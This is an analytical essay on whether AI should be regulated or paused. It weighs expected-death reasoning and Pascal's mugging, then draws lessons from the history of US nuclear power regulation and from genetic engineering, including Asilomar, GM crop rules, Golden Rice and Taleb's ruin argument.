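Leaving out future generations makes a very large difference. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk, because the people who might live later vastly outnumber those alive now. Yet counting them doesn't always require extreme caution. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while people wait. He was surprised at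 how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks, so giving them better safety methods may not always make the world safer.

### When a tiny probability seems to justify anything

An old objection to any rule that multiplies probabilities by losses is that a large enough loss will outweigh everything else, even if its probability is tiny. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can always raise the reward until the calculation favours handing over the wallet. Broughel worries that advocates of AI regulation use extinction in this way, to end the argument about whether a policy is any good.

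The rule about expected deaths limits this problem because it counts only the 8.2 billion people alive now. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing them all amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death, and nobody should delay a useful technology for that. The limit disappears if the rule also counts future people. If ten million billion people might live later, the same chance of killing them all amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. An advocate who counts future people therefore needs another way to exclude absurd claims. Her opponent needs one too, because he can invent a tiny chance that only a superintelligence will save those same people from a future plague.

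A rule that ignores every probability below some fixed level can give different answers depending on how people divide up the risk. Suppose a company trains a thousand models, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Each run falls below a cut-off of one in 100,000, but the whole programme has a risk of about one in a thousand, so the cut-off has to apply to the programme. Aviation regulators face a similar problem because airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year. They want any failure that would bring down an airliner to be less likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

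Broughel would ask advocates to prove that the problem exists and that their solution would work. It is fair to ask for proof that the solution would work, as the example of a delay that cuts no risk shows. But it is hard to prove that the problem exists when the disaster can happen only once. Nielsen also points out that any route to extinction a person can work out in detail doesn't need a superhuman mind to find it, so a detailed story can't show what a superintelligence would add.

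He still thinks it is reasonable to want more than intuition. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, they could name the material and explain how the chain reaction would work. Advocates can't describe superintelligence as precisely, but they can test parts of their argument, such as whether AI systems accept correction. If nobody can test any part of a claim, regulators have little reason to treat it differently from the mugger's.

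The AI case doesn't have to depend on tiny probabilities. Freitas Groff's averages for the probability of human extinction from AGI ran from about 0.03 to 4 percent. Both figures are small, but people often buy insurance against risks in that range. At 0.03 percent, a year's delay that forgoes saving 6 million lives would lose more lives than it saves, even if it removed the danger completely. At 4 percent, the delay would be justified if it removed about a fiftieth of the danger.

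## Nuclear power as a precedent

Reactors save lives when they replace coal plants, yet American utilities have finished none that they started after 1978 and before 2013, when work began on one at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Many opponents of AI regulation take this history as a warning. Some people who want to halt AI find it encouraging, because it suggests a society can hold back a technology for decades and otherwise carry on much as before.

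### How reactors became a special case

The physicist Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and helped to invent the type of reactor that most plants now use. "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society," he wrote in *Science* in 1972, and he was in favour of the bargain. The engineers offered almost limitless energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. In exchange they needed "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people weren't used to.

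Weinberg explained the physical reason for this vigilance in *Nuclear Energy* (1979). A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, roughly as much as all the uranium dissolved in the oceans. Operators can stop the chain reaction, but "nothing except time" can stop the decay. A week after shutdown, the core still gives off about 8,500 kilowatts of heat, and the fuel will melt if nobody cools it.

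Weinberg also worried about weapons. In the late 1970s, he recalled in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* that people had once feared electricity but had got used to it. He didn't expect them to accept reactors as completely, because "the bomb and proliferation make nuclear energy special". By 1979 he thought accidents mattered more than proliferation, since countries that wanted bombs had mostly built separate reactors to make them.

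He considered the risk of accidents across all reactors together. A well-known 1975 study had put the chance of a serious release at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. That means an average of one accident every 200 years with 100 reactors, but one every two years with the 10,000 he thought the world might eventually have. He doubted that the public would tolerate this even if the accidents hurt hardly anyone, because "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere".

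Reactors were a special case partly because people were going to treat them as one. According to an article in the bulletin of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, people associated radioactivity with mysterious rays and mutant monsters decades before anyone discovered fission.

Weinberg's remedy was better institutions. He wanted to confine reactors to isolated sites, put specialised companies in charge, and pay the staff more like pilots. At the time, the pilot of a transatlantic jumbo jet earned about $100,000 a year, while the superintendent of a nuclear plant earned $40,000.

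The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

American regulators already set limits on radiation doses. In the 1970s they also began to require plants to keep doses as far below those limits as they reasonably could, a principle now called ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable". It relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is too small to matter. With the usual figure of about a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert,

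expected deaths = 0.05 × number of people × average dose in sieverts

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 0.00001 sieverts. The model therefore predicts one extra death from cancer. Roughly 400,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra death or rule it out. Weinberg believed that low doses were much less dangerous than most people thought, but he suspected that science might never settle the question. Defenders of the model reply that studies of atomic bomb survivors and nuclear workers fit it fairly well at the doses researchers can measure.

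Critics blame ALARA for the cost of reactors, because under this model there is always a little more radiation to remove. But ALARA only requires reductions that are "reasonably" achievable. In 1975 the NRC used a figure of $1,000 for each person-rem (a hundredth of a sievert to one person) that a plant spared the public. At the risk given above, this comes to about $2 million per life saved, which is high but not absurd. Many of the most expensive rules were meant to prevent a meltdown, not to reduce small routine doses. They required fire barriers, earthquake supports and backup cooling.

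Three accidents made the public and governments more cautious. At Three Mile Island, two closed valves and several mistakes by the operators led to a partial meltdown. The plant released about 10 to 15 curies of radioactive iodine, compared with 20,000 in a British reactor fire in 1957, and nobody outside the plant was hurt. But for days officials mistakenly warned that a hydrogen bubble might explode and spread fallout (Lanouette, *Atomic Energy 1945 1985*). Chernobyl, in 1986, killed about 30 people within months, and UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 deaths from cancer among the people most exposed. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath. Germany responded to the accident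 by deciding to close all its reactors.

### How the ratchet worked

People call the tendency of safety rules to tighten after each scare, and seldom to loosen, a regulatory ratchet. In the American nuclear industry it worked roughly like this:

1. An accident, a lawsuit or a new study revealed a danger, and the regulator added a requirement.
2. The requirement often applied to plants that were already half built, so crews had to tear out finished work and do it again.
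3. While they did so, the utility went on paying wages and interest.
4. The next plant had to meet the new requirement from the start. An official who dropped it might be blamed for an accident, but nobody would blame her for a plant that was never ordered.
5. As costs rose, utilities ordered fewer plants, and builders had less chance to learn from experience.

The policy scholar Roger Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland led to new rules that affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing.

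Delay makes a plant more expensive even if nobody has to rebuild anything. Suppose a plant costs $4 billion before interest, and the utility borrows the money at 10 percent and spends it evenly over the construction period. If construction takes five years, the plant costs about $5.1 billion by the time it opens. If it takes ten, the total is about $6.7 billion.

In the United States, both problems occurred together. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, excluding interest. Some cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while plants in the 1960s had cost about $1,000. The rules multiplied as costs rose, but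 that doesn't prove the rules caused most of the increase.

### Whether regulation was the main cause

Comparing countries with different regulators is one way to find out. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. These costs leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. They found that the rapid cost increase in the United States was unusual, and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

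The table gives overnight costs per kilowatt in 2010 dollars from Pielke, who uses their data for three of the countries and a separate study for China.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000, finished after Three Mile Island |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400, begun by the late 1970s | $2,200–5,700, begun from the 1980s to 2004 |
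| South Korea | About $3,500, begun in 1972 | $1,762–2,061, begun from 2008 to 2013 |
| China | About $5,180, begun in 1987 | About $1,300, the newest design |

South Korea started by importing large foreign reactors, so it skipped the small experimental ones. In 1984 it launched a programme to choose one standard design and build it repeatedly, and a single state-owned company ran the whole fleet. France also had a single utility, which built 34 reactors in its first main series, most of them in 65 to 90 months each. Both countries had safety rules and kept building after Three Mile Island.

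Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) found this much too favourable in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They objected that leaving out interest hides one of the main problems with a plant that takes ten years to build. The French total rises from €73 billion to €106 billion if it includes interest and some engineering costs that the official figures left out. South Korea's numbers come from its own nuclear company, and nobody independent has audited them. They argued that without South Korea, the data show costs rising almost everywhere from the 1970s on. The libertarian Cato Institute has little reason to play down the effects of regulation, but its *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* also describes rising costs in France, Canada and West Germany, though on a smaller scale.

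The engineering evidence is mixed too. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) looked at 107 American plants. Engineers usually expect a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount built doubles. For American reactors the learning rate was minus 115 percent, so costs were about 2.15 times as high after each doubling of capacity. Even within a standard design, later plants cost more, and in three of the four designs studied the first plant was the cheapest.

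They then found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 for one common design. Pielke uses this figure in his case against changing the rules during construction, but it doesn't measure how much regulation contributed. Some supervisors were there because of new safety rules, while others were dealing with late drawings or crews getting in each other's way. The same researchers found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this. Productivity on recent projects was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

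Utilities also had reasons largely unrelated to regulation to stop ordering reactors. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles demand in a decade. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to 2 or 3 percent, and utilities that had expected the old rate no longer needed many of their planned plants. By the early 1980s, interest rates were well above 10 percent. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of the reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

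Vogtle's two new reactors cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes the high cost to unfinished designs, late deliveries, inexperienced workers, and components that failed their tests 40 to 80 percent of the time. The second reactor was cheaper than the first. If regulation helped cause the 30-year gap in construction, it also partly caused the inexperience, but repealing a rule now won't bring back the skilled workers.

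American regulation probably did make reactors much more expensive, especially when the rules changed during construction. It seems less likely that regulation was the whole cause, or that safety rules inevitably have this effect, since France and South Korea regulated reactors and still built a lot of them. An advocate of AI regulation can fairly say that she objects to how the United States regulated nuclear power and wants AI regulated better, though it's also fair for a critic to ask why she expects the same political system to do better this time.

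### What it cost in lives

In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They took the electricity reactors had produced, assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied it, and multiplied it by the deaths each fuel causes per unit of electricity. They estimated that nuclear power itself had caused about 4,900 deaths.

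Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that Kharecha and Hansen should also have compared nuclear power with renewables and energy efficiency. The objection seems weak for 1980, when solar panels were extremely expensive, but strong for a reactor ordered today. The death rates were also uncertain, because they came from European studies and pollution varies a lot between countries. In any case, the estimate measures the good done by reactors that were built, not how many more would have been built under looser rules.

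AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, made a rough estimate of that loss for the United States. Generating another 20 percent of the country's electricity from nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if it replaced coal, or about 2,000 if it replaced gas. The group assumed in both cases that better regulation would have got all those plants built.

Germany provides better evidence, because it closed reactors that were already running. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used a machine learning model, trained on hourly data from German power plants, to estimate how much each plant would have run without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. According to AI Impacts' summary of their results, the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from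 air pollution, $1.6 billion a year in extra running costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion. In the final version of the paper, the economists estimated the total annual loss, including the deaths, at €3 billion to €8 billion.

Supporters of the phase-out reply that Germany was expanding wind and solar power at the same time and that its coal use fell over the decade, but the same wind farms could have replaced more coal if the reactors had stayed open. A better objection is that closing the reactors and subsidising renewables were part of one political bargain, so without the closures there might have been fewer wind farms. The number of deaths is also an estimate from a model of how pollution affects health. Still, the estimated loss is so much larger than the estimated benefit that even a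 large error probably wouldn't reverse the result.

### The American regulator since 2024

Recent American policy shows that nuclear regulation can be loosened after it has been tightened, though this took more than 40 years. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress reduced fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor and told the NRC to adopt a mission statement that took account of the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners.

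Some of this has changed since then. The NRC took only about a year and a half to finish its safety review of TerraPower's new type of reactor in Wyoming, and approved construction in March 2026. In January 2026 the Department of Energy dropped ALARA from the rules for its own sites.

Faster approval won't be enough to meet the president's goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The two new reactors at Vogtle provide about 2.2 gigawatts. Adding 300 gigawatts at the same price per gigawatt would cost about $4.7 trillion, so reactors also have to become much cheaper to build.

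AI is one reason for the hurry. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify weaker nuclear rules, which could expose the public to more radiation for no clear benefit. An advocate who wants more reactors and slower AI is in an odd position, because the government is promoting reactors partly to keep AI from slowing down.

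### Two lessons for AI

At least for the United States, the history supports Ng's warning that fear can lead to rules that stifle a useful technology. It also suggests avoiding rules like the most harmful ones, which changed the requirements after builders had spent billions of dollars. A new safety test imposed halfway through training an AI model might delay the company by weeks or months, because the model is software and most of the work can usually be kept. But if every incident added a test and none were ever removed, small companies might eventually be unable to afford them. An expiry date on each new requirement would help, since somebody would then have to argue for keeping it.

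Jeffrey Heninger draws the opposite lesson in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a response to people who think that stopping AI for good would lead to disaster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that the alternative to making AGI go well was to "wait for the asteroid to hit". Scott Alexander thought it more likely than not that, without AI, civilisation would end or badly decline within a century. Others argued that only a worldwide police state could enforce a permanent ban.

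In 1973, the United States government predicted that nuclear reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Heninger asks us to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no American nuclear plant begun after that year would open until 2023. That person might well have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship was coming. Instead, nuclear power's share of electricity stayed at about 20 percent, other industries grew, and ordinary life continued.

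Heninger thinks the effect reached beyond the United States, because new industries depend on a few places with the right people and money, which are hard to recreate elsewhere. Much of today's "new" nuclear technology is old. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is less powerful than the one it is based on, which ran at Weinberg's laboratory from 1965 to 1969. He thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop other countries copying it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that limiting the use of a technology can slow its development, because it then gets cheaper more slowly.

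He acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely and that a finished model is easy to send abroad. But the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, which gives governments something to control. He also admits that most of his examples lasted about 50 years, so they are little evidence of whether a ban could last a thousand.

The nuclear case shows that a country can forgo a valuable technology without becoming a tyranny, but it is much weaker evidence that the world could stop superintelligence. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, and China's nuclear output has grown almost ninefold in two decades. By Bostrom's reasoning about imperfect bans, a restriction that some countries don't adopt isn't enough when a single exception could be fatal. Heninger's point about copying helps only while the other countries are far behind.

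American utilities could also give up reactors quite easily because they could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a firm that gives up AI may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that AI pays off sooner than reactors do. A company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians would therefore have to give up benefits that voters could already see.

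Someone can consistently think that the United States was wrong to hold back nuclear power and that the nuclear case shows AI could be held back too. But they then have to accept that a mistaken restriction may last for decades. This makes Hanson's worry about a pause that never ends harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to write the conditions for ending a pause into the law that begins it.

Governments were much less willing to give up nuclear weapons than reactors. While American utilities were cancelling plants in the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, and the world total was still rising. Treaties did have some effect, and Heninger notes that only about ten countries have the bomb, far fewer than could build one, and that the largest test took place in 1961. But the countries with the most bombs kept them, because each feared being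 without them while its rivals still had them.

Reactors and warheads are separate machines, so a government could restrict one and keep the other, but the same AI model may be able to write advertisements and plan a cyberattack. If governments see AI mainly as a way to save money, they might tolerate a long halt, as they tolerated more expensive electricity. If they think it will decide wars, they will probably refuse to stop without a treaty and inspectors to check that their rivals have stopped too.

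## Genetic engineering as a precedent

In genetic engineering, scientists who believed in the technology have repeatedly asked their colleagues to stop, though usually in only one branch of it. They did this for gene splicing in 1974, the editing of human embryos in 2019 and mirror bacteria in 2024. Most of the pressure for stricter rules on nuclear reactors, by contrast, came from regulators, courts and protesters. The scientists were clearly not hostile to biology, so their example helps an advocate who wants to restrict one kind of AI. But in the best-known case, gene splicing, the danger turned out to be close to zero, as a critic of AI regulation would have predicted.

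### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a young microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg dropped the experiment. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack later compared the field at that time to the period before Hiroshima. Laboratories were careless then. Researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

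Two years later, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms, which produces what biologists call recombinant DNA. Berg and ten colleagues, among them Boyer and James Watson, then published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have;
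- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The scientists who called for the pause admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They said the pause should last until there was either a better estimate of the hazards or a good way to stop the new molecules spreading, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year.

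Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This is true only of research done in the open. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that members of the Soviet delegation to the meeting were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. That programme later engineered antibiotic-resistant germs, one of the things Berg had asked scientists not to do.

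### Asilomar

About 150 scientists attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, had said beforehand that he thought this technology was different because accidents with engineered organisms, unlike car accidents, copy themselves and may be contagious.

The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of precaution.

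| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that shouldn't make the host more dangerous | No sucking up cultures by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Most work with DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
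| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of anything that might make a harmful product. The "weakened bacteria" were a new idea. Biologists would breed strains that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so an escape wouldn't matter much. The participants expected this to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They wanted the rules to be strictest at first, then loosened or tightened as people learned more.

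The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines on this model in June 1976. The guidelines were binding only on scientists the NIH funded, but companies followed them too.

### The city that made its own rules

That summer, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard. He held televised hearings and asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The council halted all recombinant DNA research in the city for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including doctors and clerical workers. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with extra safeguards, and the city then banned only the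 riskiest level of experiment.

Scientists resented this. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert moved some of his gene cloning to a British germ-warfare laboratory. The New York legislature also passed a restrictive bill, and Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the governor vetoed it only after furious lobbying by biologists.

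So far this resembles the early stages of the nuclear ratchet, but the first biotechnology companies came to like the Cambridge rules. In 1980 Biogen chose the city for its American laboratory, partly because the dispute there was settled, while nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Biogen even helped revive the ordinance after the city repealed it by accident. The Genetics Institute tried Somerville, which had no rules, but left after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. It moved to Boston and then Cambridge. Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted him in Cambridge.

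The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and by 2024 ninety communities there had their own biotechnology rules. Scheffler argues that the rules helped. The rules can't have been the main attraction, since the founders wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and California's industry grew quickly with lighter regulation. But they didn't drive the industry away. Biogen accepted inspections and fees, and resisted only a full annual permit review, which could have closed its plant after it had spent millions. American utilities had good reason to want their reactors protected from the same risk.

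### Chargaff's warning and Watson's regret

Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, thought the guidelines missed the point. In a 1976 letter to *Science* he wrote that people can stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon or using aerosols, but cannot recall a new form of life. He called this a "terrifying irrevocability" (quoted in the Luxembourg magazine forum, 2015). The biochemist Liebe Cavalieri likewise thought that governments could at least in theory control atomic bombs and nerve gas, but that nobody could control a harmful organism after its release.

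Chargaff and Cavalieri argued that genetic engineering was the exception and nuclear technology the manageable case. They had found a real difference, as advocates of AI regulation believe they have found, because nobody can recall a released organism. The disaster still didn't happen. Such an organism is dangerous only if it survives and does harm, and laboratory bacteria are unlikely to do either.

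Watson, by contrast, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the final statement at Asilomar, where he heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". His 1978 piece on the subject is titled *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. In a later passage reproduced on Quotewise, he concluded that scientists should never postpone clearly beneficial experiments for fear of dangers that nobody can quantify.

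One good outcome doesn't justify that rule. Under it, a hospital wouldn't isolate patients with a new disease until doctors knew how deadly it was. The people who asked for caution weren't necessarily bad forecasters, either. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, Grace (2015) concludes that the risks were close to non-existent, but points out that a scientist could have thought so at the time and still wanted to prepare for the worst. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months, which is a small sacrifice for protection against a possible epidemic.

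Watson had a better point about the politics. The scientists' openness earned them some trust, but it also frightened people, who stayed afraid after the evidence no longer supported their fear. A Somerville alderman asked the Genetics Institute how his constituents were supposed to feel about something that had scared the experts only five years earlier. An AI company that announces a pause should expect similar questions when it resumes.

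### Why the rules could loosen

The scientists at Asilomar didn't know whether engineered bacteria would survive outdoors or infect anyone, but they knew how to find out. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, and concluded that it could hardly live in the human gut, let alone start an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from a mouse virus into weakened bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice almost never became infected. Also in 1977, other researchers discovered that long stretches of meaningless DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria can't cut these stretches out, so they usually can't use an animal gene that gets into them by accident. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and kept relaxing them over the next few years, until they hardly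 affected most experiments.

*Scientific slop*, an article about AI and genetic research, gives the less flattering explanation that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade because competition increased. There was certainly pressure, as universities feared losing their researchers, companies wanted to sell insulin, and Congress was considering laws that scientists dreaded. Still, the experiments produced real evidence, and it's hard to believe that the NIH would have relaxed the rules if Rowe and Martin's mice had fallen ill.

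It is much less certain what would have happened if the evidence had been worrying but unclear. Grace doubts that the scientists would have closed a large part of their field on a suspicion of moderate danger, because they badly wanted to do the work and to keep politicians out of it. Alexander Capron, who attended, remembers in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the participants were mostly excited about the research. Asilomar shows that a halt can end after good news, but the scientists never had to decide whether to keep it going after bad news.

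### Regulating the crop or the method

Engineered plants raised the question of whether rules should apply to a product or to the way it was made. Suppose one breeder exposes wheat seeds to radiation and keeps the mutants that tolerate a weedkiller, while another inserts a gene that gives wheat the same tolerance. A government that regulates products looks at what the new wheat does, so it asks both breeders the same questions. If it regulates processes instead, only the breeder who inserted a gene needs special permission.

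The United States chose to regulate products rather than the process used to make them. In 1986 the White House published a "coordinated framework" that had existing agencies judge engineered organisms under existing laws. The European Community regulated the process through two directives of 1990, which required a separate risk assessment for anything made by genetic modification. European law exempted the older radiation methods because people had long used them safely.

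In practice, the American approach depended partly on how a plant was engineered. The Department of Agriculture's authority covered mainly plants that contained DNA from a plant pest. Many did, because engineers often insert genes using a soil bacterium that is classed as a plant pest. In 2011 a company avoided the department's review of its weedkiller-resistant grass by inserting the genes with a "gene gun" instead.

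The United States and Europe got very different results. More than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton is now genetically engineered. The European Union approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. Europe still imports large amounts of engineered soya for animal feed.

The safety record gives little support for singling out genetic engineering. The European Commission's own review, published in 2010, covered 130 projects and 25 years of research, and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The American National Academies examined more than 900 studies in 2016 and found no good evidence that eating engineered crops is worse for people than eating conventional ones. They did find that weeds had become resistant to the weedkiller farmers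 used on the engineered crops, which is a serious farming problem. That problem comes from the product and how farmers use it, so a conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance to the weedkiller would cause it too.

Europe is now moving towards regulating products. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants made by gene editing, which can change a few letters of DNA without adding a foreign gene, fall under the old directive. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Under it, edited plants that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding would be exempt from most of the requirements, unless the editing makes them tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide. The deal still needed formal approval, and the new rules were to apply only two years after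 taking effect, about a decade after the ruling.

Rules for AI can also regulate either the process or the product. A threshold based on training cost, like the one in SB 1047, regulates the process, while a law that applies to any model that can help someone make a pathogen regulates the product. The history of genetically engineered crops suggests that companies will avoid a process rule by switching to methods it doesn't cover, as they did with the gene gun, and that the rule will stay in force despite the evidence against it.

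### What the delay to Golden Rice cost

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. The rice's inventors described the first version in 2000. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay.

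The estimate assumes that the rice was ready and only regulation and opposition held it back. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, arguing that breeders were still struggling to make a version that yielded as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Their case grew stronger the next year, when Indian scientists bred one version into a popular local rice and got stunted, pale plants because the inserted DNA had landed in a gene the rice needed.

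Regulation may have caused part of the technical delay, because breeders needed permits for the field trials that would have exposed such faults. In 2013 protesters also tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. So the figure of 1.4 million is probably too high, but the true number is above zero. In the last few years the obstacle has clearly been legal. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, and farmers began to harvest it, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit because it wasn't satisfied that the rice was safe.

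### Taleb's argument about ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that the precautionary principle should apply only where a failure could cause global ruin. They put engineered crops in this category because plants reproduce and spread, ecosystems are connected, and farmers all over the world may adopt the same crop within a few years. They excluded nuclear power because even a bad accident does limited damage in one region.

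They added an argument from repetition. If each exposure has a small chance *p* of causing ruin, then the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of losing at least once in a thousand exposures is about 63 percent. However small *p* is, anyone who keeps taking the risk will eventually lose.

Biologists who defended genetically modified crops replied that Taleb's group had named no way in which one could ruin the world. Maize can't seed itself without a farmer. Genes also move between species in nature, and the sweet potato has carried bacterial DNA for thousands of years. Taleb's group had already argued that natural changes happen slowly and locally, so the bad ones die out before they spread. But conventional breeding no longer works like that. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop because most of it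 shared a trait that breeders had introduced by conventional crossing. Planting genetically similar crops everywhere is therefore dangerous whether breeders use genetic engineering or conventional crossing.

The formula also assumes that every exposure is a fresh gamble with the same odds. Much of the uncertainty about engineered crops isn't like that. Either inserting a gene has some hidden tendency to wreck ecosystems or it doesn't, and thirty years of harvests make the first possibility less likely. If *p* starts at one in a thousand and falls by a tenth with each exposure, the total risk never gets above

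0.001 / 0.1 = 1 percent

Taleb's argument is stronger for a technology in which each new product differs a lot from the last. A more capable AI model may be able to do things its predecessors couldn't, so their good record lowers *p* much less than another safe harvest of the same maize would.

Taleb and his co-authors are consistent. They approve of nuclear reactors under the same rule that they use to reject engineered crops, and they didn't invent the rule for this case. If the biologists are right, Taleb and his co-authors were wrong about the facts. An advocate who applies a rule about ruin to AI could also be consistent but wrong about the facts.

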